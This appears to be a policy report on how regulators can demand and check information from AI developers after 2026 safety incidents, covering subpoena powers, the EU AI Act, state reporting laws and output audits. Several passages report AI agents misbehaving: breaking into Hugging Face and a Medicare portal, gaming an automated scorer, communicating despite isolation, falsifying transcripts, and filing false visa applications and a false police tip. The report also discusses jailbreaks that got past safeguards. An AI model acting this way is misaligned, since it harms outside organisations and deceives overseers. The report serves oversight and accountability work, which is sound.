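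The FTC used a different power in its 2026 inquiry into AI developers. On October 14 it sent civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena, to OpenAI and Anthropic after several incidents in which their models had broken into other organisations' systems. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites a person familiar with the inquiry who said each demand ran to more than 50 pages. The FTC asked for documents on the incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. It also planned to question executives and send demands to other AI organisations. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the subpoenas to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*) but declined to discuss the inquiry, which had begun in the summer.

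A civil investigative demand is a step towards a possible lawsuit, so it has to describe the suspected violation and name the law that applies. The company normally has 20 days to ask the FTC to withdraw or narrow the demand. If the company still refuses to comply, the FTC must go to court to enforce it.

This makes the power poorly suited to national security questions. Its legal basis here is the ban on unfair or deceptive practices, which explains why the FTC wanted the companies' marketing. A developer that advertised safeguards it knew were ineffective might have deceived its customers. A developer that warned at launch that jailbreaks would occur, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, would be harder to accuse of deception, however dangerous those jailbreaks turned out to be.

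### Export investigations and congressional subpoenas

The Export Control Reform Act, which Commerce relied on for the June order, also lets the department inspect records, issue subpoenas and take testimony under oath. Exporters must keep records of their transactions for five years and produce them when BIS asks. Anyone who makes a false statement to BIS, or withholds records they had to keep, faces civil fines of more than $300,000 per violation. For wilful violations, the maximum penalty is a $1 million fine and 20 years in prison.

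These powers exist to enforce export controls, so their reach depends on whether using a hosted model counts as an export, which is disputed. Commerce could certainly ask whether a foreign company had obtained a model's weights. If it asked which prompts get past a chatbot's filters, the developer could reply that nothing had been exported, so the question was outside the department's authority. Section 705 avoids this problem because it does not require an export.

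Commerce could have used section 705 in June, since the Act was in force and BIS itself runs the surveys under that section. With a subpoena, Commerce would have put its questions in writing and given Anthropic a deadline. If Anthropic had refused to comply, Commerce would have needed a judge to enforce the subpoena, which can take weeks. But the officials who spoke to Politico did not describe Anthropic as refusing to answer questions.

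Committees of Congress can issue subpoenas on any subject on which Congress could legislate, but individual members cannot, so the June 18 letter to Lutnick from four House members was only a request. A committee can also question both the agency and the developer in a dispute. If a witness refuses to comply, the House or Senate can vote to hold them in contempt, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. The department may have little interest in doing so when the committee is investigating the administration.

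Congress is likely to use this power more often from January 2027, after Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), its advice to companies, the law firm WilmerHale expects hearings, document requests and subpoenas about Commerce's export decisions and about how developers test and monitor their models. It also warns companies to check that any voluntary commitments match what they tell Congress, federal regulators and state attorneys general. Answering informally is therefore risky for a developer, because another investigator can later use a hurried reply to one official as evidence against it.

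### The White House demand of October 2026

The administration tried to create a broader reporting duty in October. On October 4, Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, headed by Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, to coordinate AI policy. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI.) On October 9, the force's leaders announced that AI companies had to report security incidents and repair the damage.

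A disclosure by Anthropic prompted the reporting mandate. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* that, the day before, the company had told the State Department that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website during testing, one in May and 19 in August. A State Department official said that staff had processed none of them and that the model had not broken into any system. Philadelphia police said that an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a murder. According to the government, Anthropic had discovered the incidents in late September, up to two weeks before it reported them.

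The Force said in its statement that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", take swift action to remedy any harm, cooperate with law enforcement and add safeguards against a repeat. It called the process "not optional" and a national security obligation. The statement did not define an incident, specify what "immediately" meant in hours or days, or name whom to notify. Curi and colleagues point out that it also set no penalties for companies that failed to comply.

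The statement also cited no statute. It mentioned only a memorandum of understanding with the leading AI companies, apparently the voluntary White House accord that six technology companies had signed in late September. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that a week later Clayton cited the visa incident as an example of why the Force was considering mandatory reporting, which suggests that reporting was not already compulsory. The Force has 120 days from its creation, until about February 1, 2027, to send Trump its recommendations.

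Officials have since pointed to existing law in general terms. Scott Kupor, another leader of the Force, said it would develop standards for developers from current criminal and civil laws and work with the Justice Department, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI* reports that legal experts foresee difficulties because legislators did not write product liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind. The Justice Department has created its own task force to organise AI cases and liaise with Clayton's group. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* lists its functions, which include guidance on prosecutions and advice on legislation, but not requiring companies to report.

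Developers may still comply, since they want good relations with the administration and saw in June what it can do to a company it considers uncooperative. But a demand with no legal basis comes with no definition of what a company must report, no protection for the information it hands over and no procedure for challenging the request. A company could report late or leave out an embarrassing incident without breaking any specific rule.

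### Article 91 of the EU AI Act

The European Union has a power designed for AI developers. Article 91 of its AI Act, a regulation, allows the Commission to check whether providers of general-purpose AI models comply with their duties under the Act. Those duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began only on August 2, 2026, so it could not have used Article 91 during the Fable 5 dispute. The enforcement powers also include access to models for testing and orders to reduce risks, as the law firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026) explains.

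The Act requires every provider to keep technical documentation, including details of how it developed the model. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can ask for any documents that providers produce under these duties, and for additional information it needs to assess compliance. A panel of independent scientists can ask the Commission to make a request if the information is necessary and proportionate for the panel's work.

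Before requesting information, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline and the possible fines. The provider must answer and may do so through lawyers, but it remains responsible if their answers are incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

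Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request or answers it incorrectly. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with turnover above €500 million, 3% of turnover, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and let it respond. If the provider's answers to the request do not settle the matter, the AI Office can test the model itself and eventually restrict it under Articles 92 and 93.

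The AI Office sent its first requests within weeks of gaining these powers, probably on August 24. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, gives that date in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, a law firm's article published on Mondaq, gives August 29, but Euractiv had already reported the requests on August 26 in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

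Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, later said that about ten companies with the most advanced models received requests about safety. About 20 companies received requests about copyright and training data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety requests covered security, testing by outside evaluators and how companies monitor a model after its release. The AI Office also sent companies guidance on how outside evaluations should work. The copyright requests went to companies that had not published a detailed summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

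The requests' title, which Mätzler reports was "Simple request for information", could make them seem less binding than they were. In EU competition law, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives a misleading answer. The Commission must adopt a formal decision to make an answer compulsory. Mondaq describes a similar distinction for some AI systems under the AI Act, but Article 91 makes none for general-purpose models, and the Act allows fines for not answering. The German news agency dpa, in Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026), also described the requests as binding and reported that Virkkunen had named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients, along with several Chinese companies.

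In October the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic became the first serious test of the Act. Some lawyers dispute that the Act covers these incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. It exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, and some of the incidents involved models that the companies were still testing. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* replied that the rules do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave the example of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform that OpenAI's agents attacked in July. The Act's text partly supports the Commission, because the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies could argue that this means planned tests, not accidental escapes. The exemption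 would not have helped a developer in Anthropic's position in June, since Fable 5 was already on the market.

Providers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the AI Office without being asked. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, gives signatories two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. The White House's October demand had no such definitions or deadlines.

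### Reporting duties in the states

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also address reporting by frontier developers. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. New York's legislature amended its law to follow California's closely, so the two apply to much the same companies. Both focus on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

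In California, a developer has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident creates an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Large developers must also send the office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. New York sets a shorter normal deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and gives oversight to an office in its Department of Financial Services. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation in California, while New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These sums are small for companies with billions in revenue, particularly compared with the EU's 3% ceiling.

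The definition of a reportable incident matters more than the reporting deadline. California's definition covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights, and loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or is injured as a result. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning an event that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Finally, it covers a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

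The jailbreak in Fable 5 would probably not have counted, because nobody has shown that it injured anyone. The false visa applications would probably not have counted either, because the model deceived the State Department rather than Anthropic. These laws therefore give officials information about disasters and near-disasters, but not about the ordinary flaws that a government might want to assess before deciding on a harsher measure.

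The federal government may also challenge the state laws. In January 2026, the Justice Department set up a unit to sue states over AI laws that the administration considers too burdensome, and the department's new task force has taken over the unit's work. If a court struck down the state laws and Congress did not replace them, American developers would have few binding duties to report AI-specific incidents.

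### Trade secrets and compelled speech

Trade secret law restricts what a government may publish more than what it may request. Section 705 of the Defense Production Act protects information that a company submits in confidence, and a federal employee who leaks a company's trade secrets can go to prison. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may have to pay compensation if it discloses company data it promised to keep secret. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. In the EU, officials must protect the trade secrets they receive under the AI Act, and providers submit documents through a secure European Commission platform. Congress offers the least protection, because members have constitutional immunity for what they publish as part of their legislative work.

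Legal protection does not stop hackers or foreign spies from stealing the information. They would value a file that describes how to get past a model's safeguards, so a government that collects many such files also has to secure them.

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects companies from some requirements to speak. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government can usually require a business to disclose plain facts about its services if the duty is reasonable and not too burdensome. It has much less freedom to make a company give opinions on controversial subjects. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report to the state attorney general how they defined hate speech and disinformation. A reporting duty can therefore be unconstitutional even if the company does not have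 to publish the answer itself. Under these rulings, asking a developer how many jailbreaks it has found is legally safer than asking which political views its model should refuse to express.

The AI developer xAI tested these limits in a December 2025 lawsuit against another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. xAI argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation and forced it to speak. In March 2026, a federal judge declined to block the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not been specific enough about which secrets the law would make it reveal and was unlikely to win on free speech. The ruling did not settle whether the law is constitutional. A confidential request for the same information should be easier to defend than a requirement to publish it.

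A company can also object that a demand punishes it for its opinions. In August 2025, a federal judge temporarily blocked an FTC demand to Media Matters, a media watchdog, after finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. Anthropic could have raised a similar objection to an aggressive demand in June because of its earlier quarrels with the administration. Officials can reduce this risk by asking every developer with comparable models the same questions.

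### How specific a request must be

American courts give agencies broad freedom to demand information. The leading case, *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), concerned reports the FTC had ordered from salt producers. The Supreme Court held that a demand is valid if the agency has authority over the subject, the questions are not too vague and the information is reasonably relevant. An agency may even act out of "official curiosity" about whether a company is obeying the law. The ruling would make it hard for a developer to resist a well-drafted section 705 subpoena, although the company could still argue that the questions had too little to do with national defence.

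EU courts are stricter about the reasons an authority must give for requesting information. In 2011, during an investigation of cement manufacturers, the Commission sent HeidelbergCement a very long list of questions and described the suspected violations only briefly and in general terms. The company lost its first challenge, but in 2016 the Court of Justice annulled the request. The Commission had already been investigating for more than two years when it sent the questions, so it could have explained its suspicions more precisely. Without a clear explanation, neither the company nor a court could judge whether the Commission needed the information.

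A wide request can still be lawful if the Commission explains it properly. In 2020, the Commission ordered Facebook's Irish company, now Meta Platforms Ireland, to hand over internal documents containing certain search terms or risk a penalty of €8 million a day. Meta argued that the search would bring up many irrelevant and private documents. The EU's General Court rejected the challenge in 2023 because Meta had not shown that the search terms went beyond what the investigation needed. The Commission had also agreed that a few officials would examine sensitive personal documents with Meta's lawyers present before deciding which to keep. Meta appealed to the Court of Justice.

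Both cases concern competition law, but Article 91 has similar rules on stating a purpose and asking only for necessary information, so courts will probably interpret it similarly. If the AI Office asked a developer for everything it knew about jailbreaks, the request might not survive a legal challenge. The Office would have a stronger case if it named the incident and the duty it suspected the developer of breaching, and explained how each set of documents would help it decide whether the developer had done so.

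## Which training and deployment data to request, and how to check the answers

In June 2026, US officials were worried about how easily users could get past Fable 5's safeguards, how dangerous the model was without them, and whether a group linked to China was already exploiting the flaw. A developer keeps different records on each question. Some could have settled part of the dispute within days, while others would have given officials very little information.

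### What each kind of data shows

Training records cover the data and methods a developer used to build a model and the amount of computing power it needed. Models trained with more computing power tend to be more capable, so regulators use that figure to decide which models deserve attention. The figure would not have helped in June, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share training records and the dispute was about the safeguards that separate them.

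Capability tests measure what a model can do, for example how many known software flaws it can exploit. A developer should report the test conditions along with the score, including whether the classifiers were on, what tools the model had and how long it could work. OpenAI's review of its agents' attack on Hugging Face found that the agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and plenty of time and computing power (summarised in Fortune, 2026). A short test with solvable tasks could have missed this. In June, Anthropic and the government already agreed that Mythos 5 was unusually good at hacking, so more capability scores would have settled little.

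Safeguard tests show which requests get through, and they could have answered the main technical question in days. Amazon had already written up its technique, so CAISI could have repeated it, counted how often it worked and recorded what the model produced. Anthropic later proposed rating a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attacker needs, and how easy it is to find. Repeating Amazon's tests on new targets would have given early answers about how many tasks the jailbreak worked for and how much effort it took. Judging how much it added would have required testing other models too. According to Anthropic, CAISI eventually tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but the company's post gives no figures from those tests.

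Usage logs record what people asked the model and what it answered. They were the best available evidence of whether anyone besides Amazon had used the technique, and there was little to search because Fable 5 had been public for only three days. The logs would have been weaker evidence of who the users were, because Anthropic could not verify their nationality and a foreign intelligence service can use an American account. Finding no sign of the technique outside Amazon's tests would therefore have been more reassuring than finding no Chinese users.

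Counts of blocked requests are easy to collect but can easily mislead. Anthropic deliberately set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so a high count would not have meant many attackers. A sudden rise in blocked requests from one group of accounts is more informative. Incident records, such as internal reports of earlier jailbreaks, would have shown whether Anthropic already knew about the weakness and how quickly it usually fixed such problems.

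Records could have shown that testers had not found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but not that none existed. Past usage data also could not have settled Lutnick's stated concern that foreign military-intelligence users might deploy the models in the future.

### An example of a request

The request below is invented. Commerce could have sent something like it to Anthropic on the afternoon of June 12, with Amazon's report attached.

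| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Question | Since the release on June 9, has anyone used the technique in the attached report to make Fable 5 find software vulnerabilities or write exploit code? If so, which accounts did this, and what did they obtain? |
| Records | All of Anthropic's tests of the technique, including failed attempts and classifier settings; every conversation that matches the technique; a description of how Anthropic searched for matches; 3,000 random conversations about software that the search did not match; internal incident reports about the technique |
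| Period | June 9 to noon on June 12. Anthropic must preserve these records until Commerce closes the inquiry |
| Deadline | 24 hours for the test results, 72 hours for a first search of the logs, seven days for everything else |
| Personal data | Anthropic replaces names, email addresses and account numbers with codes, and removes personal details from the conversations. Commerce needs a court order to learn who is behind a code |
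| Handling | Officials read conversations at Anthropic's offices. Details of the jailbreak stay on an encrypted system that only a named list of staff can open. Commerce deletes its copies after 90 days unless an investigation needs them |
| Certification | The Anthropic executive in charge of safeguards, named in the request, signs a statement that the answers are accurate and complete, and lists anything the company did not search |
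| Reply | A named Commerce official tells Anthropic within two days of each answer whether it resolves the concern and, if not, what would |

The instruction to preserve records matters because Anthropic has a 30-day retention period. If the company deleted conversations as soon as it ended, those from launch day would disappear on July 9. The staggered deadlines would give officials the test results first, since those are most relevant to deciding whether to leave the model running. Anthropic could probably have met the first deadline, because it had already tried the same task on other models by the evening of June 12. The full answer would have arrived by June 19, eleven days before Commerce withdrew the order.

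The log search is legally harder because US law limits what communications companies may give the government without a warrant, and courts have not settled how far those limits apply to chatbot conversations. If a judge required a warrant for the conversations, Anthropic could still run the search itself and report the number of matches.

### The outside review of the Hugging Face attack

An executive's signature makes lying riskier but does not reveal honest mistakes or records that the company never looked at. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited three outside researchers to check its records directly. Two were from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety.

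Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and interviewed nine of its researchers for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They received more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

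The agents were taking a test that asked them to exploit known flaws in software. The test's creators estimated that 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate, and about 700 of these joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task and went ahead anyway.

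OpenAI first supplied an incomplete set of about 285 transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the limits of this set, OpenAI ran a simpler search for every agent that had used the main message board, which produced 1,196 transcripts. To check the new set, the investigators chose 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that the dataset contained only a little over 90% of the activity because some transcripts had gaps.

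They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently in small experiments. Logs from capable agents may therefore be inaccurate even if the company hands them over unaltered.

The investigators could not question the main model involved, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search the company's systems themselves. OpenAI limited the period under review to June 26 to July 13, which left out similar message boards that agents had used since May and the agents' later break-ins to OpenAI's own infrastructure. The agreed scope also excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether the planned repairs would fix it. METR had earlier called for root-cause investigations, which The Decoder reports could take weeks or months.

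The three investigators could not read all the transcripts, which were often millions of words long, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, to analyse them. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Its analysis contained mistakes that the investigators took some time to notice, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from what the report notes, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. But they admit they had another reason to be cautious when drafting and editing the report, because a harsh one might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again. They stand by their findings and praise OpenAI for sharing more data when they asked. A government with a legal power to demand records could set the period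 and the questions itself and would not depend on being invited back.

### Ways to check an answer

Reading a random sample of raw logs works well for common events but badly for rare ones. If officials read the 3,000 unmatched conversations in the example request and find no use of the technique, they can be 95% confident that it occurs in fewer than about one in 1,000 such conversations. (With no cases found, the upper limit is roughly three divided by the sample size.) But if users had held a hypothetical ten million conversations about software, the technique could still appear in about 10,000 of them.

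A better check on a search is whether it finds cases that officials already know about. Amazon's researchers had used the technique on Fable 5 that week, so a search that missed their sessions would be unreliable. Where they ran the tests would also matter, because customers could reach Fable 5 through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which may hold records that Anthropic does not.

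Officials can also rerun a developer's tests. Anthropic says its new classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. To confirm this with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 300 attempts if none got through, or about 470 if one did. The attempts should vary as real users' attempts would, because sending the same prompt 300 times mostly shows that the classifier recognises that prompt. Testers should use the public version of the model through ordinary accounts, in case the company has given them one with different settings. A rerun covers only techniques the testers know, and it does not show what users have already done with the model.

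Interviews can explain things that do not appear in the logs. One OpenAI researcher told Wijk and colleagues that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain why the agents followed each other's requests. The investigators could not test this because it was outside their scope. Interviews are weaker evidence when the company chooses who takes part or a manager is present. Officials should speak separately to the engineers who ran the search and ask what they left out.

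Comparing companies' answers can expose an unusual one, but the comparison is fair only if the companies searched equally thoroughly. At an Australian parliamentary hearing on October 6, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, said the company had not found any cases of its agents breaking into Australian government websites. OpenAI had by then notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Anthropic's agents may have behaved better, or OpenAI may have searched more of its records. To find out which, a regulator would have to ask both companies how far back they searched and what they counted as an incident. Comparing answers also won't reveal a problem that every company has overlooked.

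Whistleblowers can reveal records that officials did not know existed. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but mainly those whose job is to deal with safety incidents, and a report of a narrow jailbreak like the one in Fable 5 would probably not be protected. Broader protection would help, but very few people at a company may know about a particular flaw, and an employee may know only some of the facts. Officials therefore need to check a tip against the logs, as they would the company's own answer.

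### The Medicare disclosure

Officials can only request information about problems they already suspect. On June 19, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. The Australian government did not know about the break-in. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

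Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and text messages tabled in parliament to reconstruct how OpenAI disclosed the breach. OpenAI's security team had documented it by August 12, after a review that covered billions of training and test runs. The company waited until September 10 to tell the government, when it emailed the public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the vulnerability on September 15. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

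*Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) describes officials as furious about the delay. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at the October hearing. He said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first, but had learned that it was better to notify people "even with partial information". He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email. OpenAI has since begun checking its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*.

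Voluntary disclosure achieved something, since OpenAI did eventually disclose a breach that embarrassed it, but the company decided when to do so and whom to tell. Both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their discretion, and said they would welcome a legal duty to notify, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. US law would not have required disclosure either. Three days before OpenAI's email, Fortune (2026) quoted Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, on other misbehaviour by OpenAI's agents. He said existing US transparency laws "wouldn't actually cover these events".

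On November 10, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of a government review and said Australia would make reporting mandatory. The recommendation is more cautious. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes its wording as "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". The government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027, with a regulator that can impose penalties.

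A reporting deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. Under a 15-day limit like California's, starting on August 12, Australia would have heard about the breach by August 27, two weeks earlier than it did. But OpenAI took 54 days to find the breach in its own records, and a deadline that starts at discovery would not have shortened that time. Such a deadline may even give a company a reason not to look. A reporting duty therefore works better if developers must also search their agents' logs regularly and tell the regulator what they searched.

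### Privacy, leaks and workload

People discuss their health, legal problems and business secrets with chatbots. The longer a company stores these conversations, the more of them a hacker, a dishonest employee or an overreaching official could read. This risk falls on every user, though almost none of them will try to break a safeguard. Anthropic said that its 30-day retention period for Fable 5 carried "real costs for us with customers".

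Thirty days is enough for a flaw that someone reports quickly, as Amazon did, but would be too short for a problem like the Medicare breach, which OpenAI found 54 days later in records of its own internal runs. Keeping everyone's conversations for a year would catch more misuse, but keeping ordinary conversations briefly and preserving only those linked to a suspected incident would require storing less data. Records of a company's own agents in training and testing contain much less customer data, so the case for keeping them longer is stronger.

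Every additional copy of the records increases the risk of a leak. OpenAI warned users of its developer platform that their names, email addresses and approximate locations might have been in data exported from Mixpanel, an outside company that held the information. Records held by governments can leak too. According to the AI Incident Database, a former contractor of an Australian state agency reportedly uploaded personal and health information to ChatGPT in March 2025, affecting up to 3,000 people. Reading sensitive records at the developer's offices reduces this risk but makes officials more dependent on the company's cooperation and equipment.

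Searching the records is expensive too. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day and using about 7,000 specialised chips to review around 50 petabytes of data for incidents involving its agents. A company of its size can afford that, but a request on the same scale could overwhelm a small developer. Answering a request also often takes staff away from repairing the flaw.

The agency also has to read what it receives. In the Hugging Face review, AI agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis for three investigators to check. A small testing body such as CAISI would face the same problem if it asked several developers for their full logs at once. It would do better to ask for test results and a sample of the logs first, then request more only if those raised doubts. The agency also needs an inbox that someone monitors day and night. OpenAI's email to Services Australia,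 which offered a briefing and supporting evidence, went unopened for a day and a half.

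## How to compare a model's outputs with those of other released models

Anthropic's records could show who had used the reported technique on Fable 5, but not whether an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. Officials can investigate that with a comparative output audit, in which they give several released models the same tasks. Anthropic ran such a comparison in June 2026 and relied on it heavily in its defence. The comparison's value as evidence depends on how closely it followed the steps of a careful audit and how often chance alone produces a gap between two models.

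### The steps of an audit

Auditors begin by writing down which outputs caused the concern and what would count as reproducing them. In the Amazon report, the outputs were descriptions of software vulnerabilities and one piece of exploit code. A description should count only if it identifies the faulty code and explains how an attacker could reach it. "Finds the vulnerability" is too vague to score, because one model might name the faulty line while another only says that the file looks unsafe. Exploit code should count only if it works when the auditors run it on an isolated computer.

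The test material also affects the result. Amazon's researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they planted flaws, according to Katie Moussouris, the security expert Anthropic showed the report to (quoted in Willison 2026). A model may have read about a known flaw during training, so finding it again proves little about the model's skill. Planted flaws avoid this problem but may be easier to spot than natural ones. Auditors should also add tasks harder than those in the original report, because if every model solves every task, nobody can tell which is more capable.

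Auditors should choose the tests before they see any results. When CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it committed to its tests in advance and included some that were not public. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the best American models. On the tests DeepSeek chose for its own report, the gap appeared to be only about two months.

An audit needs several kinds of reference model. Closed models, which users can reach only through a company's service, show what an attacker could get that day by opening an account with another company. Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, matter because nobody can recall them and people who run them on their own computers can remove the safeguards. Older models show how long a capability has been available. Having people attempt the tasks with ordinary security tools and no AI also helps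 measure how much any of the models adds. Auditors should pick the models by a rule, such as the two strongest of each kind on a given date, so that nobody can leave out the ones that fail.

They also have to decide whether to leave the safeguards on. When CAISI evaluated another Chinese model in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), it tested American models without their outer safeguards, such as classifiers, to measure capability, and used the public versions, with those safeguards on, to measure how often the models refused. In June the relevant comparison was between Fable 5 with the jailbreak and other models as ordinary customers use them. Testing GPT-5.5 without its filters would have overstated what an attacker could get from it, unless those filters were just as easy to bypass.

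Each model then needs the same tools, time and prompting effort. In its GLM-5.2 evaluation, CAISI ran the models through a standard agent program, which lets a model act step by step, and capped how much each could read and write per task. Models with the same cap can still cost different amounts to run. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro evaluation, that model cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, depending on the benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks). Because attackers have limited budgets, an audit of hacking ability might do better to set the limit in dollars.

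Prompting effort is harder to equalise. GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower on mathematics when CAISI left out a prompt supplied by the model's developer. Using one prompt for every model therefore favours the model it suits best. A prompt from Amazon's researchers would probably favour Fable 5, because they had been looking for one that worked on that model. It is fairer to give testers the same number of hours to find the best prompt for each model, then try those prompts on new tasks. CAISI did something similar when it tested whether attackers could hijack an AI agent by hiding instructions in its emails or documents. For each model, it used practice cases to choose the best of 31 known attacks, then measured that attack's success on separate cases.

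Testers also have to give each model the same human help. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon's researchers did part of the work by hand. If testers gave that help to Fable 5 but not to GPT-5.5, they would exaggerate the gap between the two models.

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so testers repeat each task in fresh sessions. They remove model names and formatting typical of a particular model, then shuffle the answers so that graders don't know which model wrote each one. Otherwise, a grader who expects Fable 5 to be dangerous may give its vague answers too much credit. Having two people score some of the same answers shows how consistent the grading is. CAISI used AI models to grade its safeguard tests. This is faster, but a model might favour answers that resemble its own, so people should check a sample.

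Graders should also score whether a model complies separately from how useful its answer is, because a model that has stopped refusing may still give an attacker very little help. CAISI found that public jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers to malicious requests less detailed.

This need not take long. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and the two governments' testing bodies published their joint *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) a week later. These bodies could probably have audited one narrow technique well within the 18 days that the June order lasted.

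### How many runs are enough

Suppose testers run a task 20 times on each of two models. Model A succeeds 18 times and model B 15 times, so their success rates are 90% and 75%, a gap of 15 percentage points. The standard error of the gap measures how much it would typically vary by chance if the testers repeated the whole experiment:

Standard error = √(0.90 × 0.10 / 20 + 0.75 × 0.25 / 20) ≈ 0.118, or 11.8 points

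An approximate 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, here about 23 points, on either side of the measured gap. Over many experiments, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true gap. This interval runs from about −8 to +38 points, so B could be slightly better than A, or A could be far better than B. With the same success rates in 200 runs each, the standard error falls to 3.7 points and the interval runs from about 8 to 22. Ten times as many runs make the interval only about three times narrower because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

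Both sides in a dispute could misuse the 20-run result. An official might cite the 15-point gap as proof that A is more dangerous. A's developer might reply that the gap is not statistically significant and that the models are therefore equivalent, but the result is also consistent with a 38-point gap, so it cannot show equivalence. To show equivalence, a developer should say beforehand how large a gap would matter, then do enough runs to rule out a gap that large. If the limit is 10 points and both models succeed 90% of the time, each model needs at least 70 runs, and usually more, because the measured rates will rarely match exactly.

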